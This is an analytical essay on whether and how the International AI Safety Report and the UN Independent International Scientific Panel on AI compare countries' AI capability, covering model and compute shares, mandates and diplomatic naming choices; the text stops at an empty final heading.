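# How international scientific assessments of AI compare countries

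## The two panels and the ways a report can compare countries

Two international groups of experts write scientific assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) for governments. One produces the *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report), a series that began after a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Both groups describe the most advanced AI as the work of a few companies in a few countries. In its first publication, the UN Panel also gave the American and Chinese shares of AI models and computing power, but it did not rank countries by capability or estimate how far one trails another.

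Whether such bodies should go further depends partly on what their mandates allow and partly on the kind of comparison. It takes very little data to name two leading countries, but a great deal to say that one is seven months behind the other.

### The Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley wanted shared evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series. The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026). Staff at Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, share the secretariat's work.

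A team of more than 30 people wrote the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which commented on a draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers made the final decisions on the content.

An interim report came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Two shorter Key Updates followed that autumn. The first, on capabilities, is dated 15 October (Australian Department of Industry, *First key update*, 2025), and the second, on safeguards and risk management, is dated 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, *Second key update*, 2025). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could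 not keep up with the field. The second full report appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi, and seems to be the latest edition as of December 2026. The interim and full reports have come out around the summits that followed Bletchley, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, so a third full report might come out around the next one, planned for Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*).

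The 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The new edition focuses on what it calls "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise where AI is most capable, partly to complement the UN Panel's work. Its chapters cover capabilities, risks and ways of managing risks. No chapter is about where countries stand, so the report discusses this only in the course of covering other subjects.

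### The UN Panel

The UN's panel took longer to create and involved more diplomacy. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres set up a temporary group of experts, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), concluded that there was "a global governance deficit" in AI and proposed a standing scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among all countries. One reason was that few countries had a seat anywhere else. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) reports that 118 countries had taken part in none of the influential international processes on AI governance. Later in September 2024, the UN's member states included both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

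The General Assembly settled the details almost a year later, on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote (*Terms of reference and modalities*, 2025). The resolution set up the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others at which the UN Panel presents its report. The UN Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must give the Assembly one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs.

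The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs: Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Bengio, who therefore leads both assessments. On 1 July they released their first publication, the *Preliminary Report*, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

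That left about four months from first meeting to publication. According to the FAQ, written before the release, the members were to deliver an inaugural annual report for Geneva. They delivered a report labelled "preliminary", and in its press release the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) looked ahead to a "first comprehensive report in 2027", due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The lack of a ranking in the *Preliminary Report* is therefore weak evidence that the members considered one and decided against it, since they may not have had time.

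The UN Panel's terms of reference could also change. Under the resolution, the General Assembly may consider their future when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session. The FAQ dates that review to 2027.

### What the mandates allow

The General Assembly asked the UN Panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The members can write that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, as the *Preliminary Report* does (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), but they cannot tell a government which rules to adopt. Bengio and colleagues also make no specific policy recommendations.

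Neither formula rules out a ranking, because "Country A's best model outscores country B's" is a description, just as a share of computing power is. But some descriptions are more likely than others to be taken as advice. A finance minister who reads that the country has slipped to fifth place will probably take it that way, even if no advice was intended. Mila, in its account of the *Preliminary Report*, explains the absence of recommendations as a way to keep the work from becoming politicised. Someone could extend that reasoning to rankings, but that extension is not in the resolution.

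Neither panel has a mandate to build its own tests and run every country's models through them, and this less obvious limit may matter more. The General Assembly asked for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and Bengio and colleagues describe their report as a synthesis. If either panel published a ranking of countries or the size of a gap between them, it would have to rely on other people's measurements, and the comparison could be no better than those.

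Only the UN Panel has an explicit military exclusion; Bengio and colleagues' statement of scope contains none. Diplomats tightened the exclusion during the negotiations. In a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. In the final text, the resolution and the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue "are limited to" that domain. The Panel's members have read this strictly, leaving out military AI, autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain. The UN Panel therefore could not publish a full ranking of national AI power, since many readers would expect one to include military capability. A comparison of civilian models seems permissible, although the boundary is unclear because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software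 can also find them in an enemy's.

Governments could also ask the UN Panel for more. The panel wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The thematic briefs it is considering cover topics such as the environment, child safety and governance instruments. None of them compares countries, but more topics could be added.

### Five technical terms

*General-purpose AI* means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A familiar example is a chatbot built on a large language model. The term excludes programs that do only one task, such as checking eye scans for disease.

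A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model can lose the label within months as more capable ones are released.

A *notable model* is one that meets a database's set criteria for importance. The database is usually that of the research group Epoch AI. A notable model need not be at the frontier, so a count of them measures how much a country's developers produce and gives only a rough indication of how good their best models are.

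*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI, most of it in data centres full of specialised chips. The UN Panel calculates each country's share of compute by where the machines are located, though their owner or the customer renting them may be in another country.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer lets anyone download its parameters, the numbers set during training. Users can adapt the model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. A country can therefore use a very capable model that nobody there could have built.

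### Five steps of comparison

In a hypothetical year, developers around the world release 20 notable models. Companies in Avaria release twelve, companies in Belmark six, and companies in Corso and a fourth country one each. In December, the best model from each country takes the same test, marked out of 100. Belmark's scores 84, Avaria's 80 and Corso's 71. An international assessment could then report any of the following.

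| Step | Statement about the invented year | What the authors need for it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A few countries produce nearly all notable models. | A rough count by country |
| Names | Avaria and Belmark produce nearly all notable models. | The same rough count |
| Shares | Avaria produces 60%, Belmark 30%, all others 10%. | A complete list, and a rule for assigning each model to a country |
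| Order | Belmark has the best model, Avaria the second best, Corso the third. | One test that is fair to all the models |
| Gap | Avaria trails Belmark by 4 points, or by 9 months. | Scores with a meaningful distance between them, or a dated record of earlier models |

The evidence hardly changes between the first step and the second, but the text now names two governments, and all the others can see that they are missing.

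Shares call for more care because borderline cases can affect them. Suppose one of Avaria's twelve models comes from a company with its headquarters in Avaria and its research laboratory in Belmark. Counting that model under Belmark changes Avaria's share to 55% and Belmark's to 35%, even though only the rule for assigning models has changed.

Shares also rank countries, but only by how many notable models they produce. Avaria produces twice as many as Belmark, but Belmark has the better model, so a reader who took the shares for a ranking by capability would get the leader wrong. This mistake is a particular risk with the *Preliminary Report*, which gives only shares.

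Ranking countries by capability requires a common test, and the ranking can be partial. If repeating the test tends to move a score by up to three points either way, Belmark's 84 and Avaria's 80 are too close to separate, while Corso's 71 is clearly below both. Careful authors would then report Belmark and Avaria level at the top and Corso third. A different test, such as one in Corso's language, might produce a different order. This ranking doesn't require shares, because authors could rank the three best models without counting the other seventeen.

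The gap requires the most data, and it can be measured in points or in months. In points, Avaria is 4 behind and Corso is 13 behind. The gap in months is the time between the leader first reaching a score and the follower reaching it. Suppose Belmark's developers reached 71 in January, 80 in March and 84 in December. Avaria, which reached 80 in December, is nine months behind, and Corso, which reached 71 in December, is eleven months behind. Corso's gap is more than three times Avaria's in points but only slightly longer in months. Both measures are correct, but a report that gave only one could make Corso look either hopelessly behind or nearly level with Avaria. Neither measure predicts how long catching up will take.

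The later steps also go out of date faster. If an Avarian company releases a model in January that scores 88, the order at the top reverses and the old gap is no longer correct, but the shares for the previous year do not change. The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* comes about ten months before the report due in May 2027, so a gap printed in the first could be wrong for much of that time.

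## What the reports say about where frontier AI is built

The January 2025 edition of the Safety Report had a section on the gap between countries in AI research, but the February 2026 edition does not. Five months later, the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* covered the subject and gave figures for the American and Chinese shares.

### The section that disappeared

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists six systemic risks, which are risks from the spread of AI through society and the economy. Two of them concern where AI is built. The section on the "Global AI R&D divide" (research and development) is four pages long, and the one on "Market concentration and single points of failure" is five.

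A research divide separates countries, while a concentrated market has few companies, and a field can have either without the other. For example, three dominant companies could be in three different countries, or one country could have fifty small ones. AI has both, so it is easy to confuse a claim about companies with a claim about countries. Most of the later texts instead discuss companies where they might have discussed countries.

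The section on the divide reportedly put the American share of notable models in 2023 at 56%. On the five steps of comparison, this counts as a share, but it covers only one country. It is enough to show that the United States had the most notable models, since no other country can have had more than 44%, but not which country came second.

Even the 2025 report rarely mentions countries outside those pages. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and Bengio added a note on what had happened since. It discusses o3, a model from OpenAI, and R1, from "the company DeepSeek", and gives no country for either. Bengio treats R1 as a sign that researchers were finding ways to make such models cheaper to run. He doesn't use it to show how close China had come, although DeepSeek is Chinese.

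A year later, Bengio and colleagues cut the list of systemic risks to two, effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. They dropped the research divide and market concentration, but their footnote on the narrower scope mentions neither, so readers can find the omission only by comparing the two editions' contents lists. In a foreword to the later edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, still lists "concentration of power" among the subjects covered, although no section has that title.

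The focus on emerging risks probably explains the cut, since a developer's location is not an emerging risk. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is equally dangerous whichever country it comes from. The writers could also leave concentration to the UN Panel, which later covered it. Neither reason is specific to comparing countries, and the writers' account of their scope does not suggest that a government disliked the old section.

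### Companies and models without countries

*International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published between the two full editions, describes a year of progress in capabilities without comparing countries. Neither China nor Taiwan appears in the main text. The United States appears as a place where researchers gathered data, as in a study estimating that AI wrote 30% of the Python functions that American open-source contributors produced in 2024. The update mentions "state-linked" groups that use AI to prepare cyberattacks but does not name the states.

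The reports measure gaps in AI capability between one year and another. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, the best models of August 2025 answered about 26% correctly, while models released in early 2024 answered less than 5%. The length of software task that the best systems complete half the time rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. These gaps are in points and in time, as the fifth step requires, but they compare the best systems with earlier ones instead of comparing countries.

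The 2026 edition takes much the same approach. The plainest statement about location in its capabilities chapter comes in a technical supplement on electricity, where Bengio and colleagues mention in passing that the United States is "where most frontier AI models are being developed". The statement implies a share of more than half but gives no figure and mentions no other country. Location matters there because the largest training runs of 2030 may need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, which some country's grid has to supply. The same passage also uses countries as units of measurement, estimating that AI computation worldwide would need about as much electricity in 2026 as Austria or Finland uses.

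The text makes little mention of nationality. For example, a table in the opening chapter lists twelve language systems without their countries, in alphabetical order except for DeepSeek at the end. Five come from Chinese developers (GLM-4.5, Hunyuan-Large, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2), three from American developers (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5), and one each from Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland. The systems were chosen to illustrate a category, so the larger number from China does not show that it leads, and the supplement on electricity suggests that it does not.

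Where the reports do give sizes, they usually give them for companies rather than countries. Meta has announced plans to spend $65 billion on infrastructure, and OpenAI $500 billion. According to one estimate the reports cite, a single AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. The reports mention export controls on advanced chips as a possible obstacle to the development and use of AI, but not which government imposes them or on whom. The section on cyberattacks describes a November 2025 report by "one AI developer" that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a break-in, but names neither the developer nor the attacker.

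Bengio and colleagues show the same habit when they discuss how followers catch up. One way is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". They note that distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, since it needs a better model to copy, but that it can spread advanced capabilities quickly, even from models whose developers keep the parameters private. They add that new ways of spreading training over many machines and sites make developers less dependent on one huge data centre. Both developments would narrow the gap between leading and trailing countries, but Bengio and colleagues apply them to "less well-resourced actors", a phrase that covers university laboratories as well as states.

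Comparisons of open-weight and closed models can also be mistaken for comparisons of countries. In their summary, Bengio and colleagues compare the two kinds of model by how far anyone can control them. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily, but researchers and poorer organisations benefit from having access to it. A statement that open-weight models trail closed ones by some number of months would describe a gap between two ways of releasing a model, not between China and the United States. Several of the best-known open-weight families are Chinese and several of the best-known closed models are American, but Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are also open-weight, and Mistral, another open-weight developer, is French. If the best open-weight and closed models in some month both came from American companies, the lag would measure a difference between those companies.

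### The American and Chinese shares

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is more direct. Its executive summary covers the first three steps of comparison in two sentences, in reverse order. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15% (shares). Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models (names), and "a small number of countries" control critical inputs for making AI chips (concentration).

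Section 2.2 of the report, on the "handful of actors" that have trained frontier models, gives the full 2025 figures. The panel took the model count from Stanford University's AI Index and the compute figures from a study of AI supercomputers.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of those 107 models | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Share of compute in the 500 largest known clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

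The panel does not give the figures in the middle row, which come from simple division. If the 56% for 2023 was calculated using similar rules, the American share of notable models changed little in two years.

The United States looks more dominant in compute than in notable models. It has 1.7 times as many notable models as China but five times as much compute. China has nearly three times as many notable models as the rest of the world outside the United States, but only one and a half times as much compute. The panel does not comment on this mismatch. Chinese developers may get more out of each chip, some may rent machines abroad, or a notable model may need much less compute than a frontier one. The shares are compatible with all three explanations, and each would suggest something different about how close the two countries are at the frontier.

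Every other country falls into "the rest of the world". The figures show only that France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each have at most 12% of notable models and at most 10% of compute. This is partly a choice of presentation. Counting 13 models from outside the United States and China requires knowing where each one came from, so a fuller list must have existed at some stage. The choice is easy to defend, since most of the countries on that list would have only one or two models, and a single release could move a country from fifth place to third. Still, it makes the comparison least useful to the governments that could learn the most from one, which are those with some AI industry and no prospect of leading.

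The panel also reports that the private sector produced 91% of notable models in 2025. At some steps of the supply chain, one company holds 80% or more of the world market: the Dutch company ASML in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips; TSMC in making the most advanced chips; and NVIDIA in designing AI chips. In each of the markets for AI chip memory, cloud services and paid access to models, the three largest providers together hold over 60%. So even the country with three quarters of the compute in the table depends on lithography machines and chips from elsewhere. The panel reports concentration by country and by company but does not weigh one against the other.

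The document also describes the 75% figure inconsistently. In section 2.2, it is the American share of the 500 largest *known* clusters. The executive summary omits "known", and the caption to a later chart on spending describes the United States as hosting close to 75% of *global* AI compute capacity. If the 500 clusters held half of the world's AI compute, the American share of the total could be anywhere from 38% to 88%.

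That caption also cites a projected 770 billion dollars of capital investment in 2026 by five American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle), up from roughly 150 billion in 2023. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, this is about three times what the rest of the world spends, which would also give the United States 75%. But the spending figure is based on the owner's nationality and the compute figure on the location of the machines, and the five companies build data centres in many countries. The agreement between the two figures is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

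The chart beside the one on spending shows annual revenue at five AI companies. It contains the widest difference between countries in the document, though the panel does not present it that way. Total revenue is running at about 73 billion dollars a year, of which Anthropic earns 47 billion and OpenAI 25 billion. The other three companies, xAI (American), Mistral AI (French) and Z.ai (Chinese), earn about one billion between them. According to the caption, revenue is concentrated in the United States. This partly reflects the selection of companies, since the chart leaves out Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose AI income is harder to separate or to find.

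### A capability index with one line for the whole world

The UN Panel charts progress over time using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining roughly 40 tests into a single scale. The frontier rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year after that, which the panel uses to show that progress has sped up. Ranking countries or measuring the gap between them would require a measure of this kind, but the chart does not show countries separately.

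A difference in scores on such a scale can be converted into time by dividing it by the frontier's annual gain. If one country's best model scored 5 points below another's, the country would be about four months behind at the recent pace of 15.3 points a year, but more than seven months behind at the earlier, slower pace of 8.1. The panel did not provide the score of each country's best model, which this calculation requires.

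Another chart gives the best published score on three tests at each date. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, the best models now get about 95%, up from 36% in 2023. Each score belongs to the leading model at that date, but the panel did not name the model, the company that made it or the company's country.

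The text describes gaps between countries without giving their size. The panel says better access to compute would help "lagging countries", but not which countries lag, how far, or behind whom. It says adoption in the global South is "lagging far behind" the global North, and that there are "significant differences" in compute and models even among advanced economies. It also says that national security will probably restrict access to the most powerful models, and that withdrawing compute from a dependent country would have "coercive power", but it does not specify whose security or whose power. A box on Anthropic's Mythos, a model that found long-hidden flaws in widely used software, describes advanced capabilities as concentrating "within a sophisticated tier of the technology sector". The phrase refers indirectly to a few companies, most of them in one country.

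In one place, the panel compares a country's own AI with a foreign competitor and gives the size of the gap. A health assistant built into a national digital health service reached 93% accuracy in sorting patients at first contact, compared with 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". The comparison concerns a specialised medical tool rather than a frontier model, but it suggests that the panel's members were willing to report that one country's system beat another's, at least when the main text did not identify either country.

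The members also do not treat the lack of a national comparison as a shortcoming in the evidence. Their list of subjects on which there is not yet a confident scientific answer includes productivity, jobs, the environment, the supply chain and the effectiveness of regulation, but not the relative capability of countries. The list gives only examples, so the omission may mean little, but a body that considered the US–China gap an important unknown could easily have mentioned it there.

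The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI divides a country's AI capacity into infrastructure, the ability to develop talent, and the ability to govern the technology. It criticises standard frameworks for counting inputs such as investment, training programmes and institutions without measuring whether people and organisations can put them to use, but it does not attempt a better score. On the panel's view, a country's share of compute helps measure one part of its capacity but very little of the rest.

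### Naming places

The supply-chain passage has attracted attention for placing NVIDIA "in the United States", ASML "in Europe" and TSMC "in East Asia". TSMC is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, and its most advanced production is mainly in Taiwan. The omission of Taiwan looks less pointed because the panel also left out the Netherlands, ASML's home country, which is not a sensitive name. A separate box on open-source AI helps show how the panel normally refers to places.

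| Company or model | How the panel places it | Home country or territory |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | United States | United States |
| ASML | Europe | Netherlands |
| TSMC | East Asia | Taiwan |
| Qwen | "Chinese developers" | China |
| Mistral | Europe | France |
| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates |
| GigaChat, YandexGPT | Russian Federation | Russia |
| Llama, Gemma | No place given | United States |

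The panel places European companies in "Europe" both times, so "ASML in Europe" looks like a habit. It places Asian developers by country, and besides China and the United Arab Emirates, the box mentions projects in India, Japan and the Republic of Korea. TSMC is the only Asian company in these two passages that the panel places by region, most likely to avoid the word "Taiwan".

The members give no reason, but they probably wanted to avoid a dispute over Taiwan's name. Since 1971 the UN has recognised the People's Republic as the only lawful representative of China, and UN documents usually call the island "Taiwan Province of China". Writing "Taiwan" would have offended Beijing, while the UN's term would have offended many other readers. The document's disclaimers state that its geographical names imply no opinion on the legal status of any territory, but the members or their editors evidently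 did not think this was enough.

Most advanced chip production takes place in Taiwan, which China claims, and this matters strategically. The term "East Asia" obscures this because it also covers Japan, South Korea and mainland China. A minister who knows little about chips could conclude that advanced production is spread across the region or that China controls it. The table of shares is also ambiguous, since the panel does not say whether it would count a model or a data centre in Taiwan under China or under the rest of the world. This could matter because the table lists only 13 models for the rest of the world.

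The members also name few people or countries in a box on elections. They describe automated calls that used cloned voices of "a sitting Head of State" to urge people not to vote in a primary. This is recognisably the fake Joe Biden call before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, but the box names neither Biden nor the United States. They then describe a presidential election that a court annulled after digital interference, and identify the country as Romania only in a footnote. They mention a faked recording of an opposition politician that circulated before "an earlier parliamentary election", but do not name the country, even in a footnote. The members add that the cases "span multiple continents and political systems", but readers cannot confirm this from the descriptions given.

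Elsewhere they report that language models describe countries with tighter media control more favourably. The study covered 37 countries, but the text names none of them. The panel does name India for a screening programme that has examined over 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, Rwanda and Kenya for trials of AI support in clinics, and Türkiye for an experiment with AI tutors in schools. It also names Eritrea and Ethiopia as places where Tigrinya speakers get dangerous medical mistranslations, but there the software is at fault. Countries tend to go unnamed when the subject involves a government, an election or a disputed border, though the footnote on Romania is a partial exception.

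Naming countries as builders of AI seems to cause no difficulty. The open-source box in the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reads partly as recognition, since it includes Russian and Emirati models that few people would put at the frontier. The panel calls Qwen's family of models "highly competitive", which is about as close as it comes to judging the quality of one country's AI, but it does not say whom Qwen competes with or how well.

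### Comparing countries as users of AI

Both series compare countries much more readily when discussing who uses AI or whom it serves badly. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, while the figure is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They do not name the leading countries in that summary. Usage rates are a poor guide to where AI is built, since a small rich country can be among the heaviest users without having a frontier developer.

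The reports name countries when they discuss what models know. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopia. The scores measure the models' knowledge, so the low figure for Ethiopia reflects on the companies that trained the models, not on the country.

The UN Panel makes a similar comparison of effects on work. Among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show effects close to zero. The Panel argues from this contrast that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, a conclusion it could not have drawn from a world average. It also repeats a UN estimate that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, this time without listing the countries.

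The reports go furthest in comparing countries with a world map that shades almost every country by how well AI serves its people's languages. Each country's score is the availability rate for its best-served native language, based on the datasets and models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Scores run from 0.02 to 0.89. The panel doesn't publish a ranked list, but the shades show the order of the countries, and the scale beneath the map gives a rough idea of the gaps between them.

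Two design choices affect how countries appear on the map. First, a language used widely across borders, such as English, Spanish or Arabic, counts for a country only if it is the mother tongue of at least half the population. A country with English as its official language but few native speakers therefore gets no credit for the abundance of English models. Second, the colours follow the square root of the score, which makes differences among badly served countries easier to see but makes the gap between them and the best-served countries look smaller than it is. For example, a country at 0.10 is about 9% of the way from the lowest score to the highest, but its shade is about 22% of the way along the colour scale.

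The map also raised diplomatic issues. Its caption notes that the border between Sudan and South Sudan is not final, that a dotted line in Jammu and Kashmir marks the approximate Line of Control, and that Argentina and the United Kingdom dispute sovereignty over the Falkland Islands. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the map anyway, so its members do not object to grading individual countries as such.

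This map may have been easier to publish than a ranking of frontier models because a pale shade gives a country grounds for complaint. A government whose people speak a neglected language can use the map to ask for money at the next Global Dialogue, whereas a low rank would reflect on the country's own industry. A country's shade and rank could also differ completely. For example, if a country with few native English speakers trained the best English-language model in the world, its shade on this map would not change.

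## The case for describing concentration without ranking countries

Neither body appears to have published a rule against ranking countries, and no official of either seems to have explained why it does not rank them. People who favour the present practice therefore have to build their case from what officials and analysts have said on related matters, such as why the UN Panel gives no policy advice and why an assessment needs the leading AI countries. These statements support a serious argument, but the conclusion that an assessment should not rank countries always has to be inferred from them.

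In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" and expects its scientific character to make its findings "resilient to political cycles". At the members' first meeting, Guterres told them that their work was scientific, unlike the earlier High-Level Advisory Body's policy work, and should help decision-makers move "from competing claims to shared facts" (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

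The fullest reasoning for such restraint predates the UN Panel and appears in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). It argues that an assessment should be useful to policymakers but "policy-neutral", meaning that it should not prescribe actions, so that it keeps its scientific credibility and stays out of global politics. United Nations University (2025) likewise advises scientific panels to keep their independence and avoid prescriptive policymaking, though it also wants their work to be directly applicable to decisions. A ranking prescribes no action, so the case against it rests less on the Carnegie paper's definition of neutrality than on the purpose of that neutrality, which a ranking could defeat if governments quarrelled over it.

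The word "capabilities" was dropped from the UN Panel's mandate during drafting. In February 2025, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) listed "opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks" as the things to assess. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) quotes the first draft of the resolution, dated 19 March, which still included the word. By June, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) had removed it, and it did not return. The drafts give no reason for the change, and it need not imply a hidden rule against ranking countries, because what AI can do is a different subject from what each country can do, and the Panel's members assessed capabilities anyway.

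The case comes down to five reasons.

| Reason for not ranking | What someone has stated | What remains an inference | Does it count against shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments would contest the body | Giving policy advice would politicise the UN Panel's work (Bengio) | A ranking would do the same | Mainly where shares are close |
| Both leading powers must stay willing to take part | An assessment needs the leading AI countries (Pouget and colleagues; Morse and colleagues) | A ranking would put one of them off | To some extent |
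| A league table may feed a race | The race for advantage is dangerous (Bengio and Ressa) | A ranking would speed it up | Yes, especially shares of compute |
| Most states need to know about access and risk | All states should be able to engage on an equal footing (Guterres) | Knowing who is first would not help them | No |
| Comparisons of national power come close to military matters | Military AI is outside the mandate (General Assembly) | A ranking of civilian AI would come too close | Yes, especially shares of compute |

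### Disputes with governments

At the launch, Bengio gave the same reason as Mila for the lack of policy recommendations. He said recommendations would make the UN Panel's work very politicised and "pollute" it, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). His view matters more because he leads both assessments. But his reason applies to rankings only if governments would fight as hard over their place in a table as over a recommendation. A government that has promised its voters world leadership in AI might well do so, though one with no AI industry probably would not.

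Angering a government by ranking it would be riskier for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI than for an established body, because the panel is new and its funding and future are uncertain. A government that disliked its rank could not have the text changed, since the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to its FAQ, but it could go after the panel itself. The UN General Assembly hears from the co-chairs up to twice a year and may decide on the panel's future in 2027. It gave the panel no budget of its own, asking the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraging governments and other donors to contribute voluntarily. When Guterres presented his proposed members in February 2026, a South African journalist pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Global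 Dialogue. Guterres replied that he was sure there would be many ways to find funding, according to the United Nations transcript.

A government unhappy with its rank could also object to the nationalities of the people who assigned it. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality. The United States, China and Germany each have two, while more than 150 UN member states have none.

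Pouget and colleagues describe how the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation avoids some disputes by limiting its subject. The committee studies how much ionising radiation people receive and how it affects them. Governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve the reports. The committee explicitly avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of the technology, and Pouget and colleagues consider this part of the reason the arrangement works. An AI panel might leave out a ranking of countries in the same way. The parallel is limited, since radiation science is fairly stable and AI is bound up with economic and security disputes whatever the scientists choose to write about.

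The UN Panel's members are willing to publish statements that are unwelcome to some governments and companies. They wrote that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. If they accept that much controversy when they write about risks, they need a reason to think that ranking countries would cause more trouble or do less good. The World Bank's experience with its *Doing Business* ranking is one such reason.

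The shares in the *Preliminary Report* are less open to this kind of dispute because they are so uneven that reclassifying a few clusters would not change which country comes first. Governments are more likely to contest the order below second place, where the shares are close. The members avoided those arguments, intentionally or not, by grouping these countries together.

### Keeping both leading powers involved

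Pouget and colleagues wanted a new host for the Safety Report, and one of their criteria was broad participation, including "as an absolute minimum" the countries most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI. They called China's inclusion "a crucial component of the report's success" and doubted whether the network of national AI safety institutes would welcome a Chinese institute. Morse and colleagues proposed a council of 40 governments to approve the UN panel's main report. They wanted the leading AI countries to have seats by custom, because excluding them "would significantly undermine the Panel's credibility and legitimacy". The General Assembly did not create the council.

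Both proposals concern who takes part in an assessment, not what it may publish. They support an argument against ranking only if a ranking would drive away one of the two powers, and it isn't clear which. A table with the United States first is unlikely to offend the American government. China might resent second place, or it might welcome a UN document that put it only a few months behind. Inquirer Plus reported that the American government objected to the UN Panel before the panel had published anything, so the lack of a ranking was not enough to gain American support.

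An offended government could not withdraw from the UN Panel, because the members serve in a personal capacity and the resolution contains no procedure for recalling them. It could still withhold money, stay away from the Global Dialogue or discourage its companies from cooperating.

The better argument against ranking countries may be its effect on what companies disclose. Pouget and colleagues point out that much of the latest information on frontier models is proprietary, and that competition could influence what companies choose to share. A ranking would depend on that information, but a company that knew its results would decide its country's rank would have one more reason to share only the flattering ones. Reporting each country's share of known compute has a milder version of the problem, since an owner who keeps a cluster secret lowers the host country's share.

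Pouget and colleagues recommended two separate reports. Governments would help write a slow, broad UN report, which would make them more willing to accept it. Independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues thought the scientists could cover uncertain subjects, such as forecasts, that governments would be more likely to politicise if they helped with the drafting. By that logic, the Safety Report is freer to rank countries than a UN report is. In practice it compares them less, probably because its scope is narrower.

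The General Assembly did not follow the recommendation for the UN's own report. It appointed scientists whose text does not need government approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned that this arrangement might lack the legitimacy that comes from involving all governments, so the UN Panel's standing depends more on looking impartial. Guterres promised a body that "doesn't serve the interests of any country", and a ranking would cast more doubt on that promise than a paragraph on concentration does. The UN Panel's caution is therefore easier to defend than the same caution would be in the Safety Report.

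### Feeding a race

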